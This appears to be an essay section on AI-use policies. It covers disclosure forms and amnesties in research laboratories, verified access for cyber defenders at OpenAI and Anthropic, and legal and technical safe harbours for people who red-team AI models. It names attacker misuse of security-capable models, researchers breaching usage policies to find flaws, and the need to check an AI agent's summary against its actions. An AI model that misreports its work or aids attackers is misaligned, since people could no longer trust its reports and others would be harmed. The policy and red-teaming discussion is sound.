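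Anthropic's new rule, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, dates from July 2025. Applicants write their own first drafts and may then use Claude to refine them. They may also use it to prepare for interviews, but not during live interviews or take-home assessments unless the company says so. In Anthropic's examples, an applicant may ask Claude for ways to quantify the impact of a project they led, but may not have it write their answers.

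Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggests that Anthropic's ban on applicants using AI may have been hard to police and that lifting it gets candidates using the company's product. The change isn't evidence that allowing AI makes applicants more honest. Anthropic asks them to "be transparent" but doesn't tell them where or how to declare their AI use, and it gives no figures on how many follow the rule.

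The laboratory's form should be short and include a box for "none". At King's Business School, nobody could tell whether a blank form meant that a student had used no AI or had used it without disclosing it. Some direct evidence also supports asking about particular tasks, since academics wrote more complete statements with the DAISY questionnaire than without help.

*Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It* (Illingworth, 2026) offers a fill-in statement with blanks for the tool, the task, something the AI did not do, and a way to check. The third blank could make understatement harder. The student with the two-second cut-off could easily omit it from a list of uses, but she would have to lie to write that AI chose no cut-offs. However, 95 ICLR submissions contained the same copied denial, so the laboratory should decide which denials it needs rather than let members pick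 their own. This advice is based on argument.

It also makes sense to drop questions whose answers nobody will use. In January 2026, Valve narrowed what game developers must disclose on Steam. According to PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see*, the form now asks about AI content that players will see or hear, such as artwork, sound and translations, including content on the store page. It no longer focuses on tools that make development more efficient.

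A laboratory would have to draw the line elsewhere, and its form should ask more about code than about prose, because readers can judge a paper's wording for themselves but may never see a script that excluded 40 participants. The form may still need one box for AI polishing, because many journals require authors to declare it. Hora and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project stopped requiring contributors to name the model they used, to avoid giving AI companies free advertising, but a laboratory might want the name so that others can reproduce an analysis.

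The head of the laboratory should fill in the same form as everyone else. MIT's committee recommends that instructors tell students when they use AI for grading, feedback or a substantial part of their teaching material. Students notice when instructors use AI but restrict it for others, and see this as a double standard. The committee also disclosed that it wrote its report's text without AI, but ran early drafts through ChatGPT to find repetition and made some graphs with OpenAI's coding tool.

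Few institutions seem to ask staff to be open about their own AI use. Illingworth looked for the AI policies of 163 British degree-awarding institutions and found 96. None of the 96 explicitly required staff to be open about using AI for grading or feedback. MIT's listening sessions are direct evidence that double standards annoy students, but they don't show that students disclose more when their instructors do.

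### Who hears a confession, and who checks

Lab members should report their AI use to somebody who doesn't decide their careers. In the example, the data manager receives the forms and can make a student redo an analysis, while the head of the lab handles punishment and writes references. The support for this rule is an analogy with pilots, who report mistakes to NASA rather than the FAA.

A data manager in a laboratory of 20 can't remove names as NASA does, so the promise must be narrower. The manager could keep the forms with the project files and name those involved to the head only in cases of concealment, invented data or risk to participants. The head should announce these exceptions in advance, since members who see a promise broken will be slower to confess next time.

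Having to redo an analysis is itself a sanction, and it can be added to the earlier model of the choice to disclose. Suppose it adds a loss of 5 for the student, while the other values stay the same: 1 for the disclosure penalty, 20 for being caught concealing and 1 for the discomfort of lying. Confessing everything then means a loss of 6, and silence has a smaller expected loss unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. If admitting only the permitted use halves both the chance of discovery and the discomfort, as in the original example, the chance of discovery under silence has to be above 45% before full confession has the smallest expected loss. But if the manager checks declared projects as closely as all the others, the threshold returns to 25%.

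Even a 25% chance of discovery is high, because if a check uncovers forbidden use only half the time, the manager would have to check more than half of all projects. It would be easier to reduce what the student loses by confessing. If a colleague helps the student redo the analysis and that loss falls from 5 to 1, the chance of discovery needs to be only a little above 5%, so the manager could check just over one project in ten.

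The manager should review how members did the work on randomly chosen projects. MIT's committee advises against relying on AI detectors, partly because students respond with tools that disguise AI text and because detectors may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't consider a detector's result sufficient evidence by itself. The report suggests asking students for a version history, which can reveal, for example, that someone finished hours of work within a few minutes. In the laboratory, the manager could rerun the analysis from the raw data and ask the student to explain each exclusion. If an AI agent wrote the code, the manager should check both its actions and its summary.

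The Deno project promises not to penalise contributors for using AI, but under the same rule, which Hora and colleagues quote, it will reject contributions "if there is suspicion of undisclosed AI usage". Contributors could therefore lose their work because their code looks AI-generated, even if they have been honest. To avoid this, the laboratory should require specific evidence and let the member reply before anyone decides on a penalty.

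There is no direct evidence that checks like these make researchers disclose more. The nearest analogy is the Dominican tax experiment, in which a warning about prison led people to declare larger hidden debts.

Logs would make checking easier but reduce privacy. MIT runs its own AI platform, Parley, and its technical staff could in theory see every request and response. The committee wants a clear policy on this first, because people also ask chatbots about their health and relationships. A laboratory could provide one tool for data analysis, clearly labelled as logged, and leave private chats unlogged.

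A laboratory that lifts a ban should also offer a one-time amnesty for earlier AI use. Changing the rule alone may not reveal past use, as few Steam developers added disclosures to their older games. The best model is the FAA's 2010 amnesty for pilots who had concealed antidepressant use, which had a fixed deadline and protected only those who disclosed their full history. The laboratory could give members 30 days to report AI use in any past project, including uses that the new rule still forbids. It would correct errors in published papers but punish nobody who gave a complete account. The evidence for such an amnesty comes only from analogous cases.

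A laboratory should not repeat its offer of amnesty each time it edits its AI rule. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files that software projects had created specifically for their AI policies, 84 of them in 2026, and found that the projects had already revised about half. If every revision came with an amnesty, members could break the rule and wait for the next amnesty.

### Letting verified users do sensitive work

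AI companies also set rules for their customers, whom they know far less well than a head teacher knows her students. Security work is a difficult case because a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code might want to fix them or to exploit them, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. Refusing everyone would stop some attackers but also obstruct defenders. If it worked like other bans, it might also encourage defenders to disguise their requests, for instance as classroom exercises.

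OpenAI and Anthropic now give verified users more freedom. OpenAI started a pilot with identity checks in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who provide further proof that they are cyber defenders can apply for a model that refuses fewer security requests.

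Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. All applicants must verify their identity and describe their security work. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. A firm that wants to build attack tools for authorised tests must provide further evidence, such as recent credit for discovering a vulnerability listed in a public catalogue. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids.

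Neither company gives figures on whether applicants are honest about their purposes. Anthropic forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but that rule catches only attackers who state their intent, so most of the protection has to come from checking who applicants are and monitoring what they do.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 10 of whom are attackers, and all of them say they defend their employer's network. If the company believes everyone, 1% of those it approves are attackers. If it checks evidence, and this excludes nine of the attackers and a tenth of the honest applicants, it approves 891 honest users and one attacker. That is better than refusing everyone only if the benefit to the 891 is greater than the harm one attacker can do.

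A stated purpose can still be useful after approval. If a hospital's security team says it will analyse malware and then starts probing a bank's servers, Anthropic can compare what the team said with what it did. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, so it could take a random sample of approved users and estimate how many do what they said they would. This would miss organisations that Anthropic exempts from data retention and attackers who disguise their work well.

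Companies can also rely less on users' honesty by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run a powerful model in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a suggested patch, so the user can't ask the model to write an attack. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of weaknesses could still help someone who had obtained another company's code.

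### Protecting people who test AI models

Researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI models often have to break the usage policy to find them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. In their experience, uncertainty about the rules also led some researchers to delay publishing sensitive findings or to share them only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions among people who chose to do such research, so they leave out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

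Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to report a flaw promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

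The legal safe harbour relies less than verified access on what people say their purpose is, because researchers earn protection by what they do. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, but would find it harder to explain why they hadn't reported the flaw. Somebody still has to judge each case, and Longpre and colleagues argue that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that role for themselves.

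In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that join promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief says that policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. If a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne tells them to consult common best practices, which leaves it unclear who has the final say.

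The case for these protections rests on argument and on the analogy with pilots. A company could provide direct evidence by counting the flaws outsiders report before and after it adopts a safe harbour.

A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal law. Testing whether a model can generate sexual images of children might require producing illegal images. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the British government said that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" from such tests. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the government's proposal to let authorised technology firms and child-safety charities test models before release. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April.

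### Where a ban is the better choice

A ban with a narrow exception for authorised testers makes sense when a single violation can do severe harm. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, approving verified users is worthwhile only if the attacker's harm is less than 891 times the average honest user's gain. That could be true for routine security work, but it is very unlikely for help with making a dangerous virus, where one attacker could kill thousands of people. This argument depends on the size of the harm, so it holds even if a ban makes the remaining users less honest.

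A laboratory member who uploads participants' medical records to a public chatbot can't count on having them deleted, so the laboratory head should forbid such uploads even if she allows many other uses of AI. She should still be lenient with anyone who reports an upload immediately, because the laboratory may then be able to have the data deleted or warn the participants.

A ban also works well where someone can watch people comply. In the supervised rooms at Middlebury College, almost nobody used AI when it was forbidden. MIT's committee prefers supervised in-person exams to software that locks down students' computers, which it says is buggy and feels like surveillance.

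Enforcing a ban under supervision can also make it safer to relax the rules elsewhere. Graeme Bird, who teaches quantitative reasoning at Harvard Extension School, banned AI outright for years but now lets students use it to explain confusing terms and generate practice problems. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026), Bird says he has "no idea" how many students use AI. That matters less than it would in a course without exams, because his students still take a closed-book final under human supervision.

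The last good reason for a ban is that the task is meant to give people practice. The same school's writing programme forbids AI at every stage, from brainstorming to editing, because students are there to learn to develop and edit their own text. This reason again rests on argument, and it doesn't make the ban easier to enforce. MIT's committee warns that a complete ban on AI outside class may lead to undetected violations and false accusations.

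Instructors can reduce this problem by testing the skill separately. Robin Haynes and Roopali Roy, who teach biochemistry at the Extension School, forbid AI on graded problem sets but let students make study guides with it. They also hold quizzes during lectures, when students can't use AI. Recent exam averages are close to those of five years ago, though that doesn't show how many students obey the ban.

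MIT's committee also recommends explaining why a course forbids AI, rather than just calling it cheating. The head of the laboratory could ask new members to write the code for their first analysis without AI, explain that they will later need to spot errors in AI-written code, and have them talk a colleague through each step.
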